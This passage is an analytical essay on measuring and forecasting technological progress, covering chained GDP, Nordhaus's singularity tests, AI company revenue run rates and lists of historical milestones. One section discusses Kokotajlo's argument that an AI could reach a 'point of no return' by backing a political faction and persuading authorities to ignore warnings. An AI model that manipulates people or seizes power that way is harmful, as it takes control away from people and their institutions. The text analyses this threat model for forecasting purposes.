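| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brass as a share of spending (50% at the start) | 33% | 20% | 11% |
| Growth in real output, chained | 102% | 67% | 41% |

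The same technical advance adds less each year. Over the three years, output grows 63-fold at the original prices, 4.7-fold with chaining and 12% at the final prices.

But Wentworth's conclusion is too general. Brass loses weight here because people buy five times as much at a tenth of the price, so they spend half as much on it. If they bought twenty times as much, brass would gain weight. Both happen in practice. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, found that the relative price of information equipment in the United States fell by an average of 21% a year while its share of consumer spending grew by 4.7% a year. Video equipment became 11% cheaper each year, but its share shrank by 1.8% a year.

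A good that has become cheap also may not deserve its old weight. The billionth transistor is probably less valuable than the thousandth, and Wentworth himself says that GDP at 1960 prices would not measure how much better off people are. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, imagines someone turning the oceans into orange juice. This would look like an enormous economic boom at last year's prices, but people would gain only free orange juice.

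### A sector's share times its growth

With chaining, real output growth is approximately an average of the growth rates of all goods, weighted by their shares of spending. A sector therefore contributes roughly its share multiplied by its own growth. If a sector makes up 4% of the economy and its productivity improves by 40% a year, it adds 0.04 × 40 = 1.6 percentage points to annual growth. If its share falls to 1%, the same improvement adds 0.4 points.

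Few sectors have ever improved as fast as computing, but its gains have not transformed GDP growth, mainly because people spend most of their money on other things.

How the share changes depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is roughly the percentage increase in purchases of a good, relative to other goods, when its relative price falls by 1%. As the good gets cheaper, its share grows if the elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below one. The table applies Nordhaus's formula for how the share changes to the sector above, treating 40% as a continuous rate and assuming no progress elsewhere.

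| Elasticity of substitution | Share of spending after ten years | Contribution to annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.2 points |
| 1 | 4% | 1.6 points |
| 1.25 | 10% | 4.1 points |

The technology is the same in all three rows. A forecaster who knew exactly how fast computing would improve would still need to know how people would change their spending.

Nordhaus gives a real example with smaller numbers. Computers made up about 2.0% of consumption in 2000, and their relative price was falling by about 10% a year. With an elasticity of 1.25, their share would reach 2.6% after a decade, which is almost exactly what happened. The larger share raised the growth of total consumption by only 0.06 percentage points a year.

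### Productivity as a residual

Economists calculate the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) by subtracting the contributions of capital and labour from the growth of output:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × growth of capital) − (labour's share × growth of labour)

Economists can weight the growth of capital and labour by each input's share of national income because, in a competitive economy, that share equals the percentage by which output rises when the input rises by 1%. If output grows 3%, capital 4% and labour 1%, and capital receives 40% of income and labour 60%, then TFP grows by 3 − 1.6 − 0.6 = 0.8%.

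Because TFP growth is what is left over, a modest error in output growth becomes a proportionally larger error in TFP growth. If the price indices in this example overstate inflation by half a point, output grew by 3.5% rather than 3%, and TFP grew by 1.3% rather than 0.8%, which is more than 50% higher.

Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, argued in 2015 that economic statistics were missing an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus replies that businesses made 77% of US purchases of information technology in 2002, and that their gains appear in the statistics. For example, if a free internet service helps an airline use its aircraft better, the airline's measured productivity rises.

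That leaves consumers, whose purchases of information technology come to about 2.5% of GDP. Nordhaus assumes that statisticians understate growth in these purchases by 10 percentage points a year, which he considers an upper bound. This would make measured GDP growth 0.25 points too low. (His paper gives 0.025, apparently a slip.) For free services such as search engines, he estimates a further error of 0.04 points from the time people spend online, although his stated assumptions give about 0.1. He concludes that such errors hardly matter. With the arithmetic corrected, they are sizeable next to average TFP growth of 1.3% a year, but still far too small to hide an explosion in growth. Nordhaus also cites the economist Robert Gordon, who argues that the statistics missed even more of the value of earlier inventions such as indoor plumbing and antibiotics.

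A steady rate of TFP growth can also hide an increase in the research needed to sustain it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb compared rates of progress with the number of researchers involved. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, they estimate that progress per researcher halves about every 13 years, so research effort has to double in that time to keep growth constant.

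Trammell describes a class of growth models that explain steady growth differently. In these models, researchers divide their effort among ever more products, so each product improves no faster than before. That may explain part of the figure for the whole economy, but it cannot explain the figure for chips, which concerns a single product. Either way, anyone who extends the TFP trend also assumes that research effort will keep growing.

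### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Some forecasters expect computing and AI to make economic growth accelerate sharply, an event they call the singularity. Nordhaus defines it as growth of more than 20% a year. His central claim is that it depends on how easily consumers or producers can substitute information for ordinary goods, labour and materials. If substitution is easy, the fast-improving part of the economy comes to dominate and growth rises. Otherwise, further progress in computing eventually makes almost no difference to growth.

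To see how quickly growth could rise, he simulated an economy with a fixed amount of labour, capital that improves by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25 between the two. Growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. He then checked US data for seven signs that an economy is on this path:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods whose prices fall fastest | Shifts in spending reduced growth by up to 0.1 points a year | Negative |
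| TFP growth rises | Slight downward trend, 1949–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | Down 1.5% a year in 1990–2000, 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Capital grows much faster than output | Capital grew more slowly than output, 1960–2012 | Negative |
| Information makes up a rising share of capital | Intellectual property up from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
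| Wage growth rises | 2.0% a year in 1990–2000, 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

In the simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. At the recent pace, capital's share in the United States would reach that level around 2100. Information's share of capital would take more than a century to reach the same level. Nordhaus tentatively concludes that the singularity is not near.

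The dates are weaker evidence than the signs. Nordhaus extends capital's share along a straight line, a method he admits is "primitive". In his model the process is self-reinforcing, so if the model is right, the straight line probably gives too late a date. But the recent rise in capital's share may have little to do with computing, since some economists attribute much of it to housing or to errors in the data. A participant in the online discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* accepts the tests as evidence against an early singularity, but objects that they use a small amount of fairly recent data and a model with strong assumptions.

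Nordhaus intended for others to repeat the tests, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now uses six indicators from the 2021 version of his paper.

### Output as a yardstick for AI

Despite these problems, many forecasters define milestones in AI by their effect on output. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, does this for "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming influence. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which gross world product (GWP) completes a doubling within four years before the first one-year doubling begins. Even a four-year doubling takes growth of 19% a year, whereas world output at its recent rate takes about 25 years to double. The definition is attractive because it is easy to check and because a slow takeoff would give the world several years of unmistakable warning.

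Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that forecasters might never get a warning from gross world product (GWP). He thinks they should care most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and that this could happen years before GWP accelerates.

He argues that faster growth would result from advances in AI, after a delay. He compares using GDP trends to predict AI with using global temperatures to predict fossil fuel consumption. This is right about productivity but less so about GDP as a whole, because spending on data centres counts as investment when companies build them, before anyone has used the AI they will run. Part of the effect on GDP can therefore come early, though it reflects what investors expect rather than what AI can do.

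Kokotajlo also claims that AI may need different abilities, and less time, to bring about the point of no return than to speed up economic growth. To accelerate the world economy, companies would have to design products, build factories and replace workers with something cheaper. An AI that costs a million dollars a day is too expensive for that, but it could still be the power behind a political faction. It might only need to persuade the authorities to ignore the people warning about it.

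An obvious objection is that there are many more ways to be useful than to cause a catastrophe, so some acceleration should come first. Kokotajlo answers that growth will not accelerate until AI has automated an unusually large share of human work, perhaps 30%, and that by then it could probably also do something decisive. The 30% is a guess, but the arithmetic of shares supports the general point. For a sector that grows by 40% a year to raise world growth from 3% to 19%, it would have to make up more than 40% of all spending. AI could be earning a lot of money well before that, so the objection still holds for narrower measures. Kokotajlo accepts that the market value of leading AI companies would be a much better proxy than GWP. (Company revenue, a related measure, is the subject of the next section.)

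Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output did not pick up much until around 1850. The figures for world output in 1700 are reconstructions, and the conquests took some two centuries, which gave people plenty of time to notice them. Kokotajlo also warns against relying on such analogies. The example makes his order of events more believable but does not show that it is likely.

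GDP might also fail to accelerate because of how it is measured or because of government policy. Wentworth expects it to look smooth even after a huge jump in AI, because the goods and services that AI had not made cheap would dominate the total. The short post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* suggests that governments might keep AI out of industries such as housing and medicine.

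Trammell makes the measurement argument more precise. Suppose people consume only food, and its supply grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. As people get enough to eat, they spend a growing share of their money on music, and GDP growth falls towards 1%. They have as much food as they would have had without the quartet, and music as well, yet measured growth is lower. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2023) also uses new goods to explain why GDP growth has been so stable, in a theory where a constant number of them appear each year.

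Trammell thinks growth could still rise enormously. If robots could make everything, including more robots, output could grow as fast as the robots multiplied, and he points out that some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. But he thinks growth could also stall because of new goods or things in fixed supply, such as natural beaches. His median forecast is that growth will peak at about ten times its current rate.

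Christiano's definition still works, since GWP either will or will not double in that order, but it is less useful as a warning. A sharp acceleration in output would be strong evidence that AI had become very powerful, but the lack of one would be much weaker evidence that it had not. Kokotajlo's argument needs only this conclusion, which is weaker than claiming that the definition fails.

### AI in the statistics for 2025 and 2026

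The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimates that US productivity growth rose to roughly 2.7% in 2025, from an average of 1.4% over the past decade (Fortune, 2026). He believes companies are starting to benefit from their earlier investments in AI.

Growth accounting suggests other explanations. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the American policy institute CSIS, finds that labour input has been growing about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than in 2013–2019, while output has grown almost as fast as it did then. The gap between Brynjolfsson's two figures is also 1.3 points. The baselines differ, so the match is partly luck, but in both cases the economy gets its usual growth from fewer additional hours of work. AI could cause that, but so could firms shedding surplus staff after a downturn, which raises output per hour without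 any new technology.

Average productivity also depends on which industries people work in. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from The Economist, notes that tighter immigration policy has removed many workers from farming and construction. Productivity is relatively low in those industries, so the national average rises even if no one becomes more productive.

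AI's effect on the economy is easier to see in investment. The same article cites an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard that spending on data centres and related equipment accounted for roughly 90% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Research at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found that underlying productivity gains were close to zero after excluding the effect of such investment.

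Economists disagree even about how much AI investment contributes to growth. *Economists debate AI's impact on US GDP growth* (Ovide, 2026) reports that some credit it with half or more of US growth in 2025, while others consider its effect minimal. The disagreement is largely about imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $70 million on foreign chips, investment rises by $100 million but GDP rises by only $30 million. A forecaster who looked only at the investment figures would overstate the data centre's contribution to US output more than threefold.

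None of these figures isolates what AI has added by doing useful work. Brynjolfsson says it will take several more periods of sustained growth to confirm a lasting change in productivity.

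## Can revenue show how fast a new technology is advancing?

The revenue of the companies that sell a technology is a much narrower measure than GDP, where sales of AI models are a small part of a total that also covers haircuts and rents. Companies know their sales soon after each month ends, while economists may need years to confirm a change in productivity. Revenue also shows what buyers will pay, which no benchmark does. The Epoch AI newsletter *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that customers pay almost $10 billion a month for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Customers presumably expect the models to be worth at least that much to them.

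Revenue can fall while a technology advances, because revenue is price multiplied by quantity and technical progress often lowers the price. Suppose better technology lets a maker of solar panels halve its price per watt, and customers buy 80% more watts. Its revenue falls by 10%. Similarly, video equipment in the United States became cheaper so fast that its share of consumer spending shrank, even though Nordhaus's figures imply that purchases of it, adjusted for quality, grew about 10% a year faster than consumption as a whole.

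### Competition and supply

One company's revenue also depends on its competitors. Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion for January to March 2026 and more than doubled to $11.6 billion over the next three months, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Growth then slowed, and third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, according to the company's stock market filing, as reported in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals', saying that users disliked several of its recent models and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If that is right, an advance in AI slowed Anthropic's growth, and a forecaster who tracked only Anthropic would have mistaken the slower growth for slower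 progress in the technology.

Some of a developer's revenue may come from its competitors. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). These customers probably include other AI developers who train their own models on answers from Anthropic's model, Claude.

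Revenue also depends on the supply of chips. AI developers need chips both for research and for serving customers, so a company with more demand than it can meet can raise its revenue by moving chips out of research, without improving its models. But a shortage of chips doesn't seem to explain Anthropic's third-quarter results. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* reports that the company's computing costs rose by $5 billion and that each dollar of computing brought in less revenue than before.

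### Run rates and accounting rules

Most published revenue figures for AI companies are run rates, or recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that sold $5 billion last month has a run rate of $60 billion. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that the period can be a quarter, a month or a single day, and that OpenAI declined to say which it uses.

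The choice of revenue measure matters a lot when a company is growing fast. Anthropic's revenue for the twelve months to the end of September 2026 was $35 billion. Four times its third-quarter revenue was $68 billion, and the company gave a run rate of about $71 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. The run rate is the most useful of the three for a forecaster because it is the most current, but it multiplies any unusual month by twelve. In this case it agrees with the accounts. Press reports had put Anthropic's run rate at $65 billion in July, and a steady rise to $71 billion in September would mean sales of $17.0 billion over the three months, which matches the filing.

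Comparing revenue between companies is harder because they count it differently. Many customers buy AI models through cloud platforms such as Amazon's, which keep part of the price. If a customer pays $100 and the platform keeps $30, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the $70 it receives.

This difference led investors to overestimate OpenAI's revenue by about $20 billion in the autumn of 2026. They had tried to restate the company's revenue by Anthropic's method and arrived at $40 billion for August, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*, which cites the Financial Times. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) reports that OpenAI then told investors its revenue had grown by 70%, which they applied to the $40 billion to get about $70 billion. But documents OpenAI shared with its backers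 put the run rate at close to $50 billion at the end of September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026).

The lower figure does not necessarily mean that demand was weaker than investors thought. If the 70% growth started from August, OpenAI's run rate in August was about $29 billion by its own method, and $68 billion may be roughly right for September by Anthropic's method. If the growth started earlier, the investors counted some of it twice. OpenAI was between 4% and 30% smaller than Anthropic, depending on when the growth started and which accounting method is used.

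Totals for the whole industry vary even more. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four widely cited figures for 2025. The lowest, from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, is $37 billion and covers what US businesses spent on generative AI. The highest, from the research firm Gartner, is $1.478 trillion and covers all spending on AI worldwide. A forecaster who took one year's figure from one source and the next year's from another could get a growth rate that is far too high or too low.

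### The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic

You and Bye add the two companies together, so that customers who switch from one to the other don't affect the total. The first four rows of the table come from their series, and the rest from later reports.

| Run rate, billions of dollars | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | – | – | 2.1 |
| Start of 2025 | 5.5 | 1 | 6.5 |
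| Start of 2026 | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| August 2026 | over 40 | 65 | 105 |
| End of September 2026 | about 50 | 71 | 121 |
| End of October 2026 | about 50 | 81 | 131 |

Anthropic's figures for September and October come from its stock market filing. OpenAI's figure for October has the weakest support of the recent ones. It rests on a Wall Street Journal report, cited by Forlini, in which unnamed sources said that OpenAI's run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. The sources blamed the lack of growth partly on the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2.

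The combined run rate tripled in 2024 and grew 4.7-fold in 2025. It then grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026, a pace of about 7.5-fold a year. It is extremely rare for a technology company with more than $1 billion in revenue even to double it in a year, as You and Bye point out.

The figure for August probably overstates the acceleration, because it seems to use the investors' restated number for OpenAI. The combined total was between $94 billion and $105 billion by OpenAI's own method. That makes growth since January at least 3.1-fold, still faster than in 2025. But growth slowed to between 2.4-fold and 3.7-fold a year from August to October. Three months is a short period, and some of the growth may have gone to other developers. Forlini reports that Google's latest model was gaining market share.

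### Progress and diffusion

Revenue can grow because a technology improves or because more people start using what already exists. You and Bye call these progress and diffusion. They think that if AI models stopped improving tomorrow, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while. They also argue that if combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027 and progress then stops, AI will still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry, which would mean revenue more than tripling without further progress.

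Anthropic's filing offers some evidence of where its growth came from. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in twelve months. It also reports a "net revenue retention" of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Total revenue grew about 13-fold over the year, so those customers account for very roughly 70% of the present total and new customers for the rest.

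Revenue figures alone can't show how much growth came from diffusion and how much from progress, even when they separate new customers from higher spending by existing ones. Spending by existing customers can rise because diffusion also happens inside companies. A bank that gave a coding tool to one team last year and to every team this year has multiplied its spending on the same tool. And new customers may have come because the models improved.

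### From a capability index to a date

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published a method in August 2026 that relates revenue to AI ability. Its target is the "Automated Coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The method measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The group put the index at 161 and assumed it was rising by 15 points a year.

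The first step is to fit a curve to past revenue. The group found that revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which gives

future revenue = present revenue × 10^((future index − 161) ÷ 15)

The forecaster then chooses the revenue that the leading developer would have on reaching the target, finds the matching value of the index and works out when the index will get there. Suppose the leading developer's run rate is $65 billion, as Anthropic's reportedly was in July 2026, and the threshold is $650 billion. The index has to rise by 15 points to 176, which it would do in about August 2027. If the threshold is $6.5 trillion, the index has to reach 191, which it would do in about August 2028. These thresholds are illustrations, but the group's own are guesses too. The group gives more weight to a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because its threshold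 is clearer.

Using the index instead of the calendar lets the group account for changes in the pace of progress. If companies build data centres more slowly and the index rises by only 7.5 points a year, revenue takes twice as long to reach the threshold. But this works only if revenue depends on ability. When the index rises steadily by 15 points a year, "tenfold for every 15 points" and "tenfold a year" fit the data equally well. The group could tell which was right only if the index had sped up or slowed down and revenue growth had changed with it.

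The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the fit leaves out profit margins and the share of computing a company uses to serve customers, and that the relationship may not be exponential even if those stay constant. The group expects growth to slow, so it assumes revenue is growing five- to sevenfold a year, not tenfold. At fivefold, the two dates in the example move to about January 2028 and mid-2029.

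Even the lower rate may be too high. Tenfold a year matches Anthropic's record, but Anthropic started far behind OpenAI and was catching up. The two companies' combined revenue grew about 4.4-fold a year from the start of 2024 to August 2026. If the index rose by 15 points a year throughout, their combined revenue grew tenfold for every 23 points. In the three months after July, Anthropic's revenue run rate grew by 25%, equivalent to about 2.4-fold a year.

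### Extending the trend to the whole economy

You and Bye also make a cruder calculation that needs no capability index. They estimate that if AI revenue triples every year, it will match the present size of the world economy in about six years. They call this calculation very naive and do not offer it as a forecast. They use it to argue that either revenue growth will slow within six years or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy.

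The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates, starting from $105 billion in August 2026 and ending at $118 trillion, which was world output in 2025.

| Growth factor per year | Where the rate comes from | Years needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | Combined revenue, January–August 2026 | 3.5 | Early 2030 |
| 4.7 | Combined revenue, 2025 | 4.5 | Early 2031 |
| 3 | You and Bye's assumption | 6.4 | Early 2033 |
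| 2 | – | 10.1 | Late 2036 |
| 1.7 | Anthropic's revenue target for 2028 | 13.2 | Late 2039 |
| 1.25 | A mature technology company | 31.5 | Early 2058 |

Anthropic would need a rate of 1.7 to get from its October run rate to the $190–200 billion target reported in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026).

The starting value matters much less than the growth rate. If revenue triples every year, starting from $94 billion instead of $105 billion delays the forecast date by about five weeks. Accounting differences therefore matter mainly when they distort the growth rate, as they do when a series switches accounting methods.

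No single row is likely to be right, because growth rates change. You and Bye describe a common expectation that yearly growth will fall from threefold to twofold, then to 50%, then to 20–30%. If each of the first three stages lasts one year and growth then stays at 25%, AI revenue reaches about $945 billion in 2029 but does not reach the size of today's world economy until 2051.

Using today's GDP as a target for AI revenue is also a problem, because GDP counts only final goods and services, while revenue includes sales from one business to another. If an accounting firm pays $100 for an AI model and includes the cost in its customers' bills, the $100 appears in the revenue of both companies but only once in GDP. AI revenue could therefore equal today's GDP while AI produced much less final output than that.

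### S-shaped adoption

The main reason to expect slower growth is that sales of a new product tend to follow an S-shaped curve. They grow quickly while most potential buyers don't have the product yet, then level off as the market fills up. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the ratio of the captured part of the market to the uncaptured part grows by a constant factor each year. The table shows a product for which this ratio triples every year, starting with 1% of its eventual market.

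| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of eventual sales | 1% | 3% | 8% | 21% | 45% | 71% | 88% |
| Growth factor over the year | – | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

In year 3, sales are still growing 2.6-fold a year, and a forecaster could not easily tell from the figures that sales have already reached a fifth of their limit. A forecaster who assumed that sales would triple in each of the next three years would overestimate year 6 sales more than sixfold.

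One reply is that AI is a series of products, each with its own growth curve. OpenAI had revenue of only $28 million in 2022, when its main model, GPT-3, was a niche product. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then raised its annual run rate to $1 billion in 2023, and growth slowed to about threefold in 2024. You and Bye suggest that a second surge began in late 2025, when coding agents, which carry out programming tasks with little supervision, became good enough for wide use. Further surges might follow if AI becomes able to manage large projects or do other kinds of office work. On this view, growth will continue as long as new abilities keep opening new markets. The limit may be far higher than for earlier products, since AI could in principle do almost any paid work.

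This is a good reason not to assume that AI will level off at the size of today's software industry, but a weaker reason to expect growth to continue at its present pace. Two surges are little evidence for a third, and each has to be much larger than the last to produce the same growth rate. Growth in early 2026 added about $75 billion to the two companies' combined run rate. To grow by the same percentage from October's level, they would have to add more than $300 billion.

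A slowdown would not settle the question either, because growth would also slow between surges. Understanding AI leaves open whether Anthropic's third quarter was a sign that demand for its coding tools was nearing saturation. PYMNTS reports that investors responded to that quarter by cutting their year-end forecasts to about $74 billion. They appear to have been forecasting the run rate, and if so, Anthropic passed that figure in October.

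## What do lists of inventions and milestones show?

Revenue depends on prices and competition as well as technology, and a forecaster can avoid the first two by counting inventions instead. A milestone list is a dated list of events that its compiler judged important in the history of technology or life. Some start in the fifteenth century, and others with the formation of the Milky Way.

Forecasters have drawn opposite conclusions from lists of inventions and milestones. Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, concluded that innovation peaked in 1873 and is approaching a limit. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used another list to argue that progress is speeding up towards a "singularity" in about 2045. Nordhaus defined "singularity" by a rate of economic growth, but in the work on milestones it usually means the date at which a fitted hyperbolic curve goes to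 infinity.

### A peak in 1873

Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, took his events from *The History of Science and Technology* by Bunch and Hellemans, a chronology published in 2004 that lists 8,583 of them. He used the 7,198 since the end of the Dark Ages, divided the number in each year by world population, and called the result the rate of innovation. The rate was highest in the decade around 1845. He then fitted a bell curve that becomes taller and narrower as population grows:

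rate = 15.11 × P^0.3078 × exp(−0.00001732 × [P^0.3078 × (year − 1832)]²)

Here P is world population in billions, and the rate is in events per year per billion people. The curve peaks in 1873. Multiplying the rate by P gives the number of events per year, which the table shows for standard population figures.

| Year | World population, billions | Events per year per billion people | Events per year |
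|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.3 | 16 | 21 |
| 1900 | 1.6 | 16 | 26 |
| 1950 | 2.5 | 13 | 33 |
| 1980 | 4.4 | 9 | 41 |
| 2000 | 6.1 | 6 | 36 |

The rate of events per person peaks in 1873, but the number of events per year keeps rising until about 1980. The 1873 peak therefore comes from dividing by population.

Huebner defends dividing by population as the cautious choice. World output per person grew about 2.5 times as much as population during the twentieth century, and spending on education probably did too, so dividing by either would produce a steeper decline. Dividing by the number of researchers would probably have the same effect, since Bloom and colleagues found that progress now takes far more of them than it used to. All these ratios measure how much innovation the world gets from its people or its money. A forecaster predicting when the world will reach a target needs the undivided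 count, because someone has to invent a vaccine only once, whatever the population.

Huebner also estimated how close technology is to its limit. He means an economic limit: a canal from the Pacific to the Atlantic across the United States is physically possible, but nobody could afford to dig it. He added up all the events under his curve, past and future, and found that the world had reached 85% of the total in 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. (He allows that the limit may instead lie in the human brain, in which case artificial intelligence might raise the rate again.)

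These percentages depend on the choice of curve. A bell curve always falls to zero, so fitting one always produces a limit. Nobody can check whether the world reached 90% of that limit in 2018, because the limit is itself estimated from the fitted curve. Huebner also fitted an exponential curve, which has no limit, to the level of technology between 1453 and 1873, when it doubled about once a century. Extended to 2004, that curve reaches 90% of the bell curve's limit, compared with 85% on the bell curve itself. By 2018 the two figures are 99% and 90%. The two curves therefore differ mostly in their projections. Their yearly counts differ earlier, with the exponential curve implying roughly 50 events a year by 2000 and the bell curve 36, but testing the curves against actual counts depends on how completely a book from 2004 covered the 1990s.

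### Replies to Huebner

John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, objected that much progress goes unseen. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, reports his argument that a chronology may list the car as one major innovation, although a Toyota Prius uses very different technology from a Model T Ford. Smart also found that US patents per person, which Huebner had used as a second measure, had since recovered to 95% of their 1910s peak. A forum post by stbalbach (2005), in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*, relays another suggestion from Smart's review, that people may lose interest in developing technology further as it satisfies more of their needs. This would explain a real decline, whereas Smart's first objection implies that the decline is only apparent.

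Huebner thinks the list instead overstates recent innovation. It includes 37 separate events involving space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, and he argues that removing such minor improvements would make the recent decline steeper. Chronologies readily include spaceflights but mostly leave out decades of work on car engines, so he and Smart could both be right, and nobody knows which error is larger.

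Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, considers the argument that the people who produce innovations are a shrinking share of the world's population. If so, the rate per person can fall even if each innovator produces as much as before. Huebner accepts that much of the world's population lives in poor countries that contribute little to new technology, which is one reason he also looked at US patents per US resident. These peaked in 1916, 43 years after important events per person worldwide, but the difference could come from counting patents instead of events as well as from the change in population.

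Other lists show a similar trend. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that Woodley (2012) found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's series and the inventory in Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*, which weights people in the arts and sciences partly by how much space encyclopaedias give them. The correlation with an index based on Isaac Asimov's chronology of science is 0.853. Woodley also divided the number of events in Bunch and Hellemans by the population of developed countries only, and the result also correlated with Huebner's series.

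This makes it unlikely that the decline comes from the tastes of two authors. But Murray's inventory ends in 1950, so it cannot confirm a decline after that. Historians and encyclopaedia editors also read each other, and any two series divided by the same fast-growing population will tend to fall together. Two per-person series can be highly correlated even if the total number of events rises in one and falls in the other. The Adam Smith Institute estimates that the Asimov-based index fell roughly fivefold per person over a century in which population grew almost fourfold, so the number of events fell by about a fifth. On Huebner's curve, the number rose by about 40% between 1900 and 2000.

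In *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) used language models to search Wikipedia for technological innovations and record when and where each one first worked. They found 54,079 up to 1999, more than seven times as many as Huebner used. Innovations per person have risen enormously over the very long run. In the last century they stagnated in many European countries but rose steadily in the United States. The world average could still have fallen, because population grew fastest outside Europe and the United States, but the steady American rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that inventors everywhere are running out of things worth inventing.

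Counts drawn from Wikipedia may overstate recent progress, because its volunteers can document a product from 1985 more easily than one from 1785. Buera and colleagues checked their counts against patents, but only for recent decades and mainly to compare countries, so the checks provide little evidence about whether the list covers the eighteenth century as fully as the twentieth.

### Shrinking gaps between milestones

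The lists that suggest acceleration are much shorter and go back much further. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes that François Meyer was perhaps the first to describe, in 1947, a law of acceleration in natural and human history. Meyer's evidence from human history was four dates at which he thought development had picked up: 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. The gaps are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, so each is about 40% as long as the one before. If they kept shrinking at that rate, the next upswing would come in about 2014, and infinitely many more would follow before 2200.

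In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) assembled thirteen sets of turning points reaching back to the Big Bang. One version of his combined list has 27 entries, from the origin of the Milky Way, 10 billion years ago, to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dates to five years before 2000. On average, each entry is about 2.3 times as old as the next. Kurzweil reproduced this list as evidence that a singularity is near. Modis fitted exponential and logistic curves, preferred the logistic, and concluded that the rate of change had already peaked.

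*Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* points out that the data in Modis's list could fit either the first half of a logistic curve or a sequence that ends in a singularity.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, compared this list with one by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. Panov's has 20 entries, and the two men had no sources in common. Only one entry has more or less the same name and date on both lists. Korotayev took the rate of development at each milestone to be one divided by the number of years until the next, and found that a simple hyperbola fitted Modis's list almost perfectly:

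milestones per year = 2.054 ÷ (2029 − year)

This gives about one milestone per thousand years in the first century CE and one per hundred years around 1830. For Panov's list, the constant is 1.886 and the date is 2027.

Korotayev has many complaints about how both men chose, described and dated their milestones. He began to take the lists seriously only when they led to almost the same formula, which also resembles one that others had fitted to world population. But he does not expect infinitely fast progress in the late 2020s. World population stopped following its hyperbolic curve in the early 1970s, decades before the date at which that curve goes to infinity, and he thinks development in general has also begun to slow.

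The critical dates in the table are singularities or peaks, depending on the curve.

| Analyst | Data | Critical date | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huebner | 7,198 events per head of population | 1873 | Decline towards a limit |
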